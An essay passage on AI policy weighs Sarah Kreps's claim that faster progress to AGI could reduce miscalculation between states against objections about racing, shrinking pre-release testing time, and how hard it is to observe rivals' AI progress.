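Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner could make the world more stable. AGI means AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. She worries that the longer the period before AGI lasts, the more chances governments have to misjudge each other. Once AGI exists, she expects it to help by simulating crises and showing leaders how a rival might interpret their actions.

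Her argument assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published tests, computing use and other signs. She acknowledges that states can copy or conceal code, and that a state that is open about its progress may lose out to one that is not.

Shortening a dangerous period reduces the total risk only if it doesn't make each year much more dangerous. Ten years with a 0.5% annual chance of war carry a total risk of about 5%, while five years at 1.5% carry about 7%. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that racing makes each year more dangerous because companies and governments cut corners. He notes that outside testers now typically get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months.

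The strongest objection is that rapid progress does not produce the openness Kreps assumes. METR found that rapidly improving models were becoming harder to measure, even though it had access that no rival government would have. A rival can also infer very little about detection probability from published tests and computing use. If an intelligence agency needs a year to assess a rival's targeting software, and the rival replaces it every three months, the assessment will be about four versions out of date when it is finished.

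Kreps could reply that a defending state with AI as advanced as its rival's could use it to search for its own forces and so learn what the rival might find. This would help much less if faster development left one state far behind the other.
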